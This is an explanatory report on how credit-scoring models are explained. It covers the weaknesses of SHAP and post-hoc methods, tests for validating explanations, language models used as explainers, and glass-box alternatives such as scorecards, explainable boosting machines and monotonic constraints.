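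An attribution can even be zero for a fact that settles the prediction. Take an invented model that gives these default rates to four equally common kinds of borrower:

| | Low card use | High card use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No missed payments | 5% | 25% |
| Missed payments | 20% | 20% |

An applicant with missed payments and high card use has a predicted rate of 20%, which is 2.5 points above the average of 17.5%. Knowing only about the missed payments raises the prediction from the average to 20%, and knowing only about the card use raises it to 22.5%. Missed payments therefore add 2.5 points if they are considered first and subtract 2.5 if they are considered second, which averages to zero. The explanation attributes all 2.5 points to card use, although anyone with missed payments has a rate of 20% however much they use their cards.

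*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that similar failures occur in models with yes-or-no outputs and any number of yes-or-no inputs. It calls an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of facts that guarantees the result, and shows that an irrelevant input can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. A borrower who was told that card use was the reason would waste money by paying off the cards, even if a defender of SHAP could reply that it was designed to explain a difference from the average and that high card use is associated with higher predictions.

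These examples are contrived, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight real data sets, including one on credit approvals. They trained ten networks on each, picked 20 cases and varied one input at a time within 10% of its range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether the model's output was sensitive to the input and in which direction it would change. LIME and some other methods based only on the model's behavior near the case did much better on some of the tabular data, but not reliably.

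The experiments used small neural networks and small changes, so they provide little evidence about how often the problem affects boosted trees. They also don't show that US refusal notices name the wrong factors, because a notice doesn't have to predict what a change would do. The problem is more serious in Europe if a lender uses SHAP to tell people how different data would have affected the decision. A lender can rule out the falling curve by requiring that predicted risk never falls as card use rises, but the curve could still be flat near the applicant, and the attribution would not reveal that.

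### Who benefits from the ambiguity

The lender chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the reference data, while the applicant sees only the resulting explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this control makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for settling disputes. Everyone wants the most informative explanation when a lender's staff are looking for errors in a model, but if an applicant might contest a refusal, the lender has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge.

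Suppose the lender suspects that it recorded one of the applicant's missed payments by mistake. It could choose reference applicants with one missed payment each, which would make card use the main reason. Every number in the explanation would be correct, but if the model had many inputs, the letter might omit the missed payments.

Bordt and colleagues show how much choice a lender can have in explaining a decision. In a simple artificial example, changing the reference data from one group of people to the whole population moved almost all the attribution from one input to another. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. When they replaced boosted trees with logistic regression, fewer than half of one typical person's counterfactuals still worked. Other researchers have shown that a dishonest lender can also manipulate explanations.

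Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner with access to the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. If society is unwilling to give lenders this much discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no solution except to forbid black-box models and use interpretable or otherwise constrained ones, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also favours for high-stakes decisions. Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are useful for debugging and research, where the people involved share a goal.

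The argument is convincing for lenders that can choose an explanation after seeing the case. It is weaker if a lender must choose its explanation method and reference data in advance and use them for everyone, because it then can't tailor them to a refusal that is hard to justify. Lenders' and applicants' interests also partly overlap, since a lender loses business when it wrongly refuses a good borrower. The CJEU's 2025 standard rules out false explanations but doesn't specify which of several accurate ones a lender should give.

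An applicant can't run the lender's model, so testing it directly helps only if someone else does it. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in a white paper for the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, suggest treating explanations as a public good and creating an intermediary to handle them. The intermediary could choose the comparison itself, leaving the lender much less discretion.

### Five tests

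A lender, validator or outside examiner can check a post-hoc explanation in at least five ways:

| Test | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the calculation | Random error is changing the reasons | The method may make the same mistake every time |
| Change the reference data | The reasons depend on the comparison | Other comparisons might still change them |
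| Compare several methods | The reasons depend on the method | The methods may share a fault |
| Alter the named inputs | The reasons had little effect on this prediction | Other inputs may matter just as much |
| Plant a known answer | The method or software is faulty | The real model may be harder to explain |

LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random samples, so repeating the calculation is a useful test. The lender could explain the same 1,000 refusals ten times each and count how many of the letters would differ. A more demanding test is to change each applicant's file slightly between runs, for example by one percentage point of card use.

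The lender could test how much the explanation depends on the reference data by comparing each applicant with several random samples of past borrowers, with those who only just passed, and with last year's applicants. A reason that stays at the top in every comparison is fairly safe to report. If the top reason changes, the lender has to decide which comparison fits the purpose of the explanation, because no calculation can settle that.

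Altering the named inputs is the most direct test, because it uses the lender's own model to check the claim. For the invented applicant, replacing one input at a time has these effects:

| Change to the applicant's file | Prediction | Fall from 24% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card use from 85% to 20% | 12% | 12 points |
| No missed payments instead of two | 10% | 14 points |
| One missed payment instead of two | 19% | 5 points |
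| History from 14 months to ten years | 21% | 3 points |

SHAP and this test both rank missed payments first when the reference applicant has no missed payments, and both rank card use first when the reference applicant has a single missed payment. The test therefore confirms the calculations but doesn't show which comparison to use.

Changing inputs one at a time can miss joint effects, as in Shanklin and colleagues' example of two overlapping problems. The lender should therefore also change all the named inputs together. Replacing both card use and missed payments with the first reference applicant's values lowers the prediction to 6%, below the 10% cut-off. These two reasons are enough to account for the refusal, while the short history alone is not.

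Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying and calculate how much is needed. Suppose a prediction can change by at most one percentage point for each 1% change in an input. According to their formula, five random trials within a 5% range have a 92% chance of finding an effect of more than one point. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 trials for similar confidence. The formula doesn't apply to boosted trees, because their predictions can jump. But trees have a limited number of split points, so a lender can check one input exactly by trying a value between each pair of neighbouring splits.

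A simple test is to run the explanation software on a model whose correct explanation is already known, such as the old scorecard. If the reference is someone in the safest band of every row, SHAP should attribute 0.7 in log odds to card use, 0.6 to missed payments and 0.3 to the short history, matching the 7, 6 and 3 points lost. Any other result points to an error, such as the wrong reference file or scale. A correct result shows only that the software works for a model that adds up separate points for each input.

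A harder version of the test trains a black-box model on data in which the true importance of each input is known. Alonso-Robisco and Carbó did this at the Bank of Spain in *Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions* (2022), and published the study again in a journal in November 2025. They generated artificial loan data, controlling how much each input affected default, and trained boosted trees and neural networks on it. They then compared the true ranking of the inputs with the rankings from SHAP and from permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among borrowers and measures how much worse the model becomes. SHAP was generally more accurate, particularly for boosted trees, but the results could vary significantly with the data and the model.

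This study supports using SHAP for an overall ranking of inputs, but it did not test explanations of individual refusals. The inputs were only weakly correlated, and the working paper warns that both methods would perform differently with stronger correlations. A ranking can also be wrong because the model never learned the planted pattern. The researchers reduced this risk by making sure their models predicted well.

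A validator shouldn't accept an explanation just because it looks sensible. On a medical data set, Bordt and colleagues found it hard to distinguish a 96%-accurate model's SHAP explanations from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

### Acting on an explanation

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still lead to a bad decision. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, studied this with researchers from Stanford. Its *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes tests of tools from seven technology companies and several open-source tools, which Blattner and colleagues say included SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. The tools had to explain logistic regression, boosted trees and some of the companies' own credit models. The researchers assessed the tools' fidelity, consistency and usability. They defined usability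 as whether the output helped a lender do what the law requires.

One task was to make a model less discriminatory. The companies first listed the ten inputs that contributed most to differences between groups of applicants. In two responses, they then recommended dropping some of these inputs and retraining the model, which did not significantly improve fairness and often made the predictions much worse. Automated tools that searched for fairer models did better.

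A likely reason is that other inputs carried much of the same information, so the new model could use them instead. An attribution describes an input's role in the existing model, not what would happen if the lender built a new model without it. The failure was in how people used the explanations and doesn't show that the lists of inputs were wrong. FinRegLab concludes that some explanation tools can provide important information about how models work.

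### Language models as explainers

Large language models can turn a list of factors into a readable letter, and a lender might want them to choose the factors too. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both uses in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, using LendingClub data with 24 inputs per loan. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model. For 500 loans, they ranked the inputs by their contributions to the regression and by their SHAP values for the trees. They then gave the same task to three language models: GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

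When the language models were given the correct ranking and only had to repeat it, they made one mistake in 3,000 outputs. Claude wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years". The task asked only for a list, so the result doesn't show that a letter in full sentences would be as accurate. A letter could name the right factor but get the direction of its effect wrong or invent a cause.

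The language models did much worse when they had to choose the four most important inputs themselves. They received the borrower's data, the outcome of the loan and the predicted probability of default, and in some tests also two worked examples. The table shows how many of the correct four they found on average:

| Language model | Regression, no examples | Regression, two examples | Trees, no examples | Trees, two examples |
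| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would give 16.7%, so several of these results are worse than chance. Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models relied on general ideas about what matters in lending. The choice of comparison may also have lowered the regression's scores, because Geng and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the borrower's value, which measures each input's contribution relative to zero. Few people would compare borrowers with zero unless it were a typical value for every input.

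Newer language models are far more capable than these three, but greater ability alone would not solve the problem. Many credit models could give the same borrower the same probability of default, so the borrower's data and one prediction are not enough to work out which inputs the lender's model relied on. A language model that could run the credit model would be much better able to identify those inputs, because it could alter the inputs or calculate SHAP values itself. The lender could then check its results with the same five tests.

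Li gives language models a larger role. One writes explanations, another makes predictions from them, and a third uses the errors to improve the instructions. Li reports that this method predicts customer departures, patient survival and clicks on live video more accurately than competing methods. But because the explanations help produce the predictions, the method is a new kind of predictive model and does not explain the boosted trees that a lender already uses.

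For now, it is safer to calculate the reasons with a tested method and use the language model only to word them. A simple program can then compare each reason in the letter with the supplied list, a check that would have caught the confusion between two months and two years.

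## How to build a glass-box credit model

A lender can avoid having to test post-hoc explanations by restricting the model's formula before training, so that the numbers that add up to the prediction are also the reasons for it. The restriction can be tight, as in a scorecard with three bands per input, or looser, as in a model that learns a curve for each input.

### Scorecards and weight of evidence

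A lender starts a scorecard by dividing each input into bands, by hand or with a small decision tree. Missing values usually get a band of their own, according to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026). The lender then replaces each band with its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(share of all defaulters in the band / share of all non-defaulters in the band)

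Some papers, including *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) and *AI-BAAM* (2025), invert the ratio, so a positive value means a safer band. It helps to check the sign convention before reading another lender's table.

The logarithm makes the measure suit logistic regression. The odds of default within a band equal the overall odds multiplied by the ratio in the formula, so their logarithms add. If 5% of all borrowers default, the overall log odds are −2.94. The band for card use of 70% or more has a weight of evidence of 1.10, which raises the log odds to −1.85, or a 13.6% chance of default. If card use were the only input, its regression coefficient would therefore be exactly 1. On the invented scorecard, overlap with the other rows reduced it to 0.35.

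The same shares help the lender decide which inputs to keep. An input's information value is the difference between the two shares in each band, multiplied by the band's weight of evidence and added up over the bands:

| Card use | Share of defaulters | Share of non-defaulters | Weight of evidence | Information value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30% | 20% | 50% | −0.92 | 0.275 |
| 30% to 69% | 50% | 40% | 0.22 | 0.022 |
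| 70% or more | 30% | 10% | 1.10 | 0.220 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | | **0.517** |

An input that doesn't separate defaulters from non-defaulters scores zero. The measure scores each input separately, so two credit bureaus' figures for the same person's card use would both score 0.517, even though the second adds no new information.

*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) stresses that the bands are part of the finished model, because the lender has to apply the same cut points to every new applicant. It adds that regulation may forbid a scorecard from rewarding people for withholding information. If applicants who left out their income defaulted less often in the past, the lender might have to override the points for the "missing" band.

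### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces the bands with curves:

log odds of default = base + *f*₁(card use) + *f*₂(missed payments) + *f*₃(length of history)

A scorecard is the special case in which every curve is a step function with a few steps. The curves can also be smooth lines, sums of small decision trees or small neural networks. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, train one small network per input. They constrain the model to use few inputs, keep the curves smooth and make some of them only rise or only fall.

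Suppose the lender fits such a model and sets each curve to zero at the values of the first reference applicant, who uses 20% of their card limits, has missed no payments and has ten years of history:

| Term | Reference applicant | Refused applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Card use | 0 | +0.8 |
| Missed payments | 0 | +1.0 |
| Length of history | 0 | +0.2 |
| **Log odds** | **−3.0** | **−1.0** |
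| **Probability of default** | **4.7%** | **26.9%** |

The lender can work out the effect of any change by subtraction. Approval at the 10% cut-off requires log odds of about −2.2 or lower. Removing the missed payments brings the applicant to −2.0, or 11.9%, and cutting card use to 20% brings them to −1.8, or 14.2%. Neither change is enough alone, but both together bring the applicant to −2.8, or 5.7%. The lender could not use an attribution from the boosted trees this way, because the effect of each change depended on the rest of the file.

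The terms add up only in log odds. Two missed payments always add 1.0 to the log odds, but they raise the reference applicant's probability of default by 7 percentage points, from 4.7% to 11.9%, and the refused applicant's by 15 points, from 11.9% to 26.9%. A letter that gave the effect in percentage points would be correct for only one person.

### Shapley values by subtraction

For the boosted trees, finding the applicant's Shapley values took eight runs of the model and an average over six orders. An additive model needs neither. Let *x* be the applicant's values and *r* the reference applicant's. For any group *G* of inputs that take the applicant's values, the prediction in log odds is:

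*v*(*G*) = base + sum of *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) over inputs in *G* + sum of *f*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ) over the other inputs

Now switch one more input, *i*, to the applicant's value. Only its own term changes:

*v*(*G* and *i*) − *v*(*G*) = *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *f*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ)

The right-hand side doesn't contain *G*, so the step is the same in every order. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these steps with weights that add up to 1, and the average of identical numbers is that number:

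φ(*i*) = *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *f*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ)

The applicant's Shapley values are therefore 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2, and the lender can calculate each with one subtraction and no sampling. With many reference applicants, the lender subtracts the average height of the curve among them. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) shows more generally that the Shapley values of any model are weighted sums of the parts of an additive breakdown. For a complex model, the breakdown has a part for every combination of inputs, so finding it takes a lot of computation.

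The shortcut works only if the lender explains the log odds and fills in missing inputs from a fixed reference applicant or from all the reference files. If the lender uses only files that resemble the applicant's, correlated inputs affect each other's attributions again.

An additive model also requires choosing a reference. If the reference applicant has one missed payment, worth +0.6, the refused applicant's missed payments now contribute only 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and card use, still at 0.8, becomes the main reason for the refusal. The one improvement over the boosted trees is that the contributions of card use and history don't change, whereas the same change of reference moved all three of the trees' attributions.

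The lender can't avoid choosing a reference point by using the base, because the base's level is arbitrary. The lender could add 0.5 to the whole curve for card use and subtract 0.5 from the base without changing any prediction. Only differences between two points on a curve are meaningful.

### Explainable boosting machines

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model whose curves come from boosted trees. *InterpretML* (2019) introduced the EBM and a free software package, also called InterpretML.

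Training works as it does for ordinary boosted trees, except that each tree may split on only one input and the model adds only a very small fraction of its output. The first tree splits on card use, the second on missed payments and the third on length of history, and then the order repeats. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) puts the number of rounds at up to ten thousand. The fraction has to be small because the inputs overlap. If the first tree could remove as much error as possible, the model would attribute to card use the risk it shares with missed payments, and the curves would depend on which input came first.

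After 5,000 rounds, card use has 5,000 trees. Since none of them uses any other input, they add up to a single curve, a step that *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) illustrates for one round. The curve is a table with one value for each narrow range of card use. According to InterpretML's documentation page *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the model makes a prediction by looking up one value per input and adding them. Ordinary boosted trees can't be reduced to one curve per input, because a tree that splits on both card use and missed payments can't be added to either input's curve.

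The software no longer exactly matches its published descriptions. According to InterpretML's documentation page for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the default settings since February 2024 have mixed the strict rotation with "greedy" steps, at a ratio of ten greedy steps to one in rotation. A greedy step uses whichever input is expected to bring the largest improvement. This can improve accuracy but may change the curves, so a validator should record the setting. A lender that wants the original behaviour can set the ratio to zero.

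Like a basic scorecard, single-input curves miss any risk that arises only when two facts occur together. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) proposed adding a small number of terms that each depend on two inputs. Thirty inputs make 435 possible pairs, so a fast procedure ranks them by how much of the remaining error each could explain, and the model keeps only the top ones. A person can read each pair term as a coloured grid with one input along each axis.

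Suppose the lender adds a term of +0.2 for people with both heavy card use and missed payments, and zero for everyone else. The applicant's log odds rise to −0.8, or a 31% probability of default. The Shapley formula splits the 0.2 equally, so card use contributes 0.9 and missed payments 1.1. The calculation still takes only a few lookups, but the equal split is again a convention. The lender could instead give the combination as a separate reason, since the model has a term for it.

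### Monotonic constraints

A curve that is easy to read can still be unacceptable. If only a few past borrowers missed four payments, and most of them happened to repay, the curve for missed payments will fall between three and four. An applicant who had missed three payments could then lower their estimated risk by missing a fourth. A monotonic constraint prevents this by requiring that estimated risk never fall as missed payments increase. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, says that validation teams would reject a scorecard in which heavier card use lowered the estimated risk, however well it fitted the data. Tan requires the constraint to hold for every possible applicant, not just on average.

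Boosting software can enforce the rule during training by rejecting any split that would move the prediction the wrong way. Scorecard builders can get the same effect by choosing bands whose weights of evidence only rise or only fall, as *AI-BAAM* does with bank-statement data from small Malaysian businesses.

The alternative is to correct a finished curve with isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order, weighted by the number of borrowers at each value. Suppose the curve gives 1.3 for three missed payments and 0.9 for four, and the training data has 30 borrowers who missed three and 10 who missed four. Both values become (30 × 1.3 + 10 × 0.9)/40 = 1.2.

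EBM's developers generally prefer to correct the curve after training, and they explain why in *Monotone models*, a GitHub discussion started by the user Garve. If a model contains two copies of an input and the lender constrains only one, training can give the other a curve that cancels the effect of the constraint, while the plot of the first still looks monotonic. Correlated inputs allow the same thing to a lesser degree. But some users in regulated industries needed every input to be monotonic, and one of the developers agreed that constraints during training were best for them, because no unconstrained input could then cancel the effect.

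InterpretML's function for making a curve monotonic doesn't change pair terms, so the total can still move in the wrong direction. For example, if the curve for missed payments rises by 0.3 between two and three missed payments, but a pair term falls by 0.4 for people with low card use, their total falls by 0.1. The documentation advises removing every pair term that includes an input that has to be monotonic.

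Even a model in which every curve rises can reward bad behaviour. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, trained an additive neural network on a public credit data set that counts late payments by how late they were. They constrained each curve to rise, and required a given number of later payments to count at least as much as the same number of less late ones:

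| Number of late payments | 30–59 days late | 60–89 days late | 90 or more days late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Two | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A borrower with one late payment of each kind has a total of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If the borrower leaves the least late payment unpaid for another month, that payment moves into the middle column and the total falls to 0 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4, so the model rewards paying later.

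This happens because a second late payment adds less than the first. The second in the middle column adds only 0.3, while the first in the mildest column adds 0.8. The model could prevent the problem only if no step in a milder column were larger than any step in a more serious one. Chen and Ye prove that if the curve for the more serious kind becomes flat anywhere, the curve for the milder kind must then be flat everywhere, so the model would ignore the milder late payments altogether. They instead put all three counts into one joint term, which gives the borrower 3.1 before the delay and 3.2 after it, with no loss of accuracy. The drawback is that the joint term is a three-way table, which has 27 entries even if no count goes above two.

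### Rule lists and integer risk scores

A rule list asks yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and stops at the first answer that settles the case. Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, give an example for short-term loans in the UK:

1. Has the applicant been in their current job for five years or less? If so, refuse.
2. Has the applicant ever defaulted? If so, refuse. Otherwise, lend.

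This format is called a fast-and-frugal tree. To build one, the software finds the best cut-off for each input separately, ranks the inputs and compares several short trees. Gadzinski and Castello then train neural networks on the inputs in the tree and plot how pairs of those inputs interact. A person studies the plots and may add at most one branch per question, so the black-box networks help improve the tree but never make a decision.

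The model refuses an applicant at the first question they fail, and that question is the explanation. This is clear, but it leaves out any later questions the applicant would also fail. Someone refused for a short job history might wait years to lengthen it, then find that an old default still rules them out.

An integer risk score is a scorecard with few rows and small whole numbers. The applicant's additive model converts neatly if one point is worth 0.2 in log odds. Card use gets 4 points, missed payments 5 and the short history 1, and the lender refuses anyone with more than 4 points in total. If each point is worth more, rounding can distort the model. At 0.5 per point, card use and missed payments get 2 points each and the short history gets none, so it drops out of the model.

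Specialised programs avoid this by searching for good whole numbers directly, so that one row can offset the rounding in another. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, list RiskSLIM and FasterRisk among them, and mention CORELS, which does a similar job for rule lists. CORELS can also prove that no other list built from the same candidate rules achieves a better balance between errors and length.

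### Using SHAP to choose ten inputs

An additive model with 87 curves is transparent, but few people would read them all. Schwartz and colleagues propose using a black-box model to select fewer inputs. The lender trains boosted trees on all the inputs, ranks the inputs by their SHAP values, trains a glass-box model on the top ten or twenty, and discards the boosted trees. SHAP's faults matter less here than in a refusal letter, because a poor ranking can weaken the glass-box model but can't misstate the reasons for its decisions.

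The models were trained on Lending Club loans issued up to July 2015 and tested on later ones. Accuracy hardly improved beyond ten inputs. An EBM with 20 inputs had an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.674 for an EBM with all 87 and 0.669 for the full boosted trees.

The published rankings suggest that the black-box step was not essential. The boosted trees and the full EBM had the same top ten inputs, in a slightly different order, and nine of the ten were also in logistic regression's top ten. The boosted trees' main advantage was that they produced the ranking fastest. On data with stronger interactions, the lists might differ more.

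A ranking also doesn't show whether an input belongs in a credit model. The ten inputs include living in New York State and having no recorded length of employment. Using the second could help or hurt applicants because they left a box empty. Schwartz and colleagues include expert review as a final step, which is realistic with only ten inputs.

### Turning a fitted equation into a rule

Lumadjeng and colleagues start with a formula that is transparent but too long to read. It multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a power that training determines:

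*z* = α × (input 1)^β₁ × (input 2)^β₂ × … , with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

They then simplify it in four ways and test each version as a separate model. The pruned version keeps only the inputs with the largest powers. The directional rule keeps the same inputs but replaces every power with +1 or −1, so a person can read it as "predict default when this is high and that is low". The scorecard and the tally turn each input into a yes-or-no condition, split at the median. The scorecard gives each condition one to five points, and the tally counts how many conditions are true. For example, powers of 1.4, −0.9 and −0.4 become 5, 3 and 1 points on the scorecard and one point each in the tally.

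The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits data with few defaults or frauds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of bad cases in the data.

| Data set | Random | Full formula | Pruned | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Credit card default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
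| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Pruning barely reduced performance, even when it cut the loan formula from 42 inputs to about six. Discarding the sizes of the powers reduced performance only slightly on three of the four data sets. Turning inputs into yes-or-no conditions reduced it substantially on nearly every data set. This last result doesn't establish how scorecards perform in general, because Lumadjeng and colleagues split every input at its median to isolate the effect, whereas a real scorecard has several bands with carefully chosen cut points.

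The loan data has the same flaw that LIME exposed in the earlier Lending Club models. Inputs such as total interest received exist only after the loan is paid out, so the results are of little use for assessing new applicants. The loan rule also lists high income as a sign of default, an error anyone can spot by reading the rule. A monotonic constraint would have prevented this error. In the pruned formula, income has a power of only 0.22, compared with 1.92 for interest received, but the directional rule counts them equally.

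A simplified rule can predict well without reproducing the original model. On the credit card data, the directional rule was as accurate as the full formula, but the two ranked many borrowers differently. A lender must therefore make its decisions with the same rule it shows people. If it used the full formula to decide and the directional rule to explain, the rule would be another post-hoc explanation.

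Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed four of the versions to 34 people with relevant backgrounds, without revealing how accurate they were. On average, participants found the simplified rules easier than the pruned formula, but their preferences differed by profession. Finance and risk staff chose the directional rule in 57% of cases and a scorecard or tally in 29%. Researchers in AI and machine learning chose a scorecard or tally in 72% of cases. The finance group had only 14 people, so this is only weak evidence that lenders should test formats on their own staff.

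### What can go wrong

The most serious problem is that different curves can produce the same predictions. Statisticians call this concurvity. It arises, as *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) explains, when some combination of the other inputs' curves can closely imitate a curve for one input. Suppose the model includes card use from two credit bureaus whose figures always match, and together they should add 0.8 for the applicant. Training could arrive at any of these splits:

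| | First bureau | Second bureau | Missed payments | Largest term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even split | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 | Missed payments |
| One copy only | +0.8 | 0 | +1.0 | Missed payments |
| Partly cancelling | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.0 | Card use, first bureau |

The applicant's probability of default is 26.9% in every row, but the main reason changes in the last row. Each row faithfully describes its own model, so none of the usual faithfulness tests would reveal the problem.

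It does show up if the lender retrains the model on several random samples, because the two curves will move in opposite directions while their sum stays the same. The lender can also calculate each input's contribution for every borrower and look for strongly correlated pairs. The simplest fix is to drop one of the two inputs or merge them. When both are worth keeping, the lender can add their contributions and report a single reason, which restores the 0.8 in every row. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) add a penalty during training for correlation between contributions, and report that it reduces concurvity without much loss of accuracy. The penalty makes the curves more stable, but it can't show which of two matching inputs is the real cause of defaults, because the data doesn't contain that information.

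Too many pair terms can make the model unreadable. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) gives the default setting as ten, but according to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, it is now three times the number of inputs for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a borrower repays. A lender with 30 inputs would get 90 pair terms, each a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells. An input such as card use would appear in about six of them on average, so reading its effect would mean combining one curve with six grids. InterpretML suggests starting with more pairs than needed and dropping the least important. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* automates this with the LASSO, a method that shrinks the weights of weak terms to zero. On the Lending Club data, Schwartz and colleagues found that adding nine pair terms improved their measure of accuracy by at most 0.4%, so leaving them all out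 would have been reasonable.

A pair term only corrects the sum of two curves, so it can also look absurd on its own when it is harmless. One of Schwartz and colleagues' grids appeared to show that people with small loans and high incomes were more likely to default than people with large loans and low incomes. They thought this contradicted basic financial sense. But if a small loan and a high income each subtract 0.3 and the pair term adds 0.1, the total is −0.5, which still means a much lower risk than average. A validator should add the two curves to the grid before judging it.

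Plots of a model don't reveal the problems that opaque inputs cause. In the card fraud data that Lumadjeng and colleagues used, most inputs are anonymised mixtures of the original facts. A person can see exactly how "component 14" affects the result and still learn nothing that would help a customer. An input may be too opaque if nobody can describe it plainly in a refusal letter. Even familiar inputs can have this problem. The FICO score ranked first or second in all of Schwartz and colleagues' models, but telling customers they were refused because of their score doesn't explain what lowered it.

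Inputs that summarise a borrower's history need care. Suppose an applicant used 60%, 70% and 85% of their credit limits over three successive months. The trend, measured as the last month minus the first, is 25 points. If they had used 80% in the first month, the trend would be only 5 points, so a model that treats a rising trend as risky would rate them safer for having borrowed more. A constraint on the final model can't fix this, because the fault is in the input. Tan recommends summaries that never fall when a month's figure rises. One is the highest use so far, which is 85% in both cases. Another is a running total that keeps a share of its previous value each month, for example half, and adds the new figure. This gives 135 for the first history and 140 for the second. Both summaries are easy to describe in words.

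Jagged curves are usually a sign of noise. An EBM can divide card use into as many as 1,024 ranges. With 100,000 past borrowers and a 5% default rate, each range would hold about 98 people and five defaulters, and chance alone could easily make that three or eight. If the model fitted these chance differences, an applicant's predicted risk might jump when their card use went from 84% to 85%. The lender can check for noise by plotting the curve with error bars, which the software calculates by training the model on 14 random samples of the data. A bump that appears in only a few of the samples is probably noise.

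Using fewer ranges makes the curve smoother. A monotonic constraint also helps, but it removes only the dips, not the sudden rises. InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* describes a third option, in which the first rounds of training split each input at random points, so that the broad shape of the curve forms before the details. Too much smoothing can erase real steps. If a bank's policy changes at 90 days late, for example, borrowers on either side of that line may behave differently, and the curve should show the difference.

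## How much accuracy a glass-box model gives up

On ordinary tables of credit data, the best black-box models score from zero to about seven AUC points higher than glass-box models, where one point is 0.01. The large gaps come from comparisons with logistic regression. Few researchers also tested a stronger glass-box model, such as an EBM, but those who did found a small gap or none.

### What a fair comparison needs

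How much accuracy a glass-box model gives up depends most on which model is chosen. Plain logistic regression misses curved effects and combinations of inputs, while an explainable boosting machine (EBM) can capture many of them and stay readable. A researcher who tests only logistic regression is therefore measuring the accuracy lost by assuming straight-line effects, and may overstate how much is lost by requiring a readable model.

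A fair comparison also needs equal effort on each model and sound data. Ye and Chen (2025), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, found that more complex models were more accurate on loans from Prosper, a US peer-to-peer lending platform. But they compared a standard logistic regression with a neural network with three hidden layers and a random forest tuned by grid search. They tested no additive model. They also counted loans still being repaid as non-defaults, although some may have defaulted later.

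A lender uses its model on future applicants, so the model should be tested on later borrowers than those it was trained on. If both groups come from the same period, a flexible model can benefit from patterns that won't last, such as the effects of a temporary promotion. The broadest recent benchmark does not do this. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 models on 14 data sets using five-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on four-fifths of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats until each fifth has been used for testing. They say future benchmarks should include later periods and other lenders.

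AUC measures only how well a model ranks applicants, so a comparison should also check the predicted probabilities. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment). Lower is better. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports a score of 0.162 for logistic regression at a lender where 15.2% of applicants default. Giving every applicant the same estimate of 15.2% would score better, at 0.152 × 0.848 = 0.129. The regression ranked applicants usefully, with an AUC of 0.734, but its probabilities must have been badly off.

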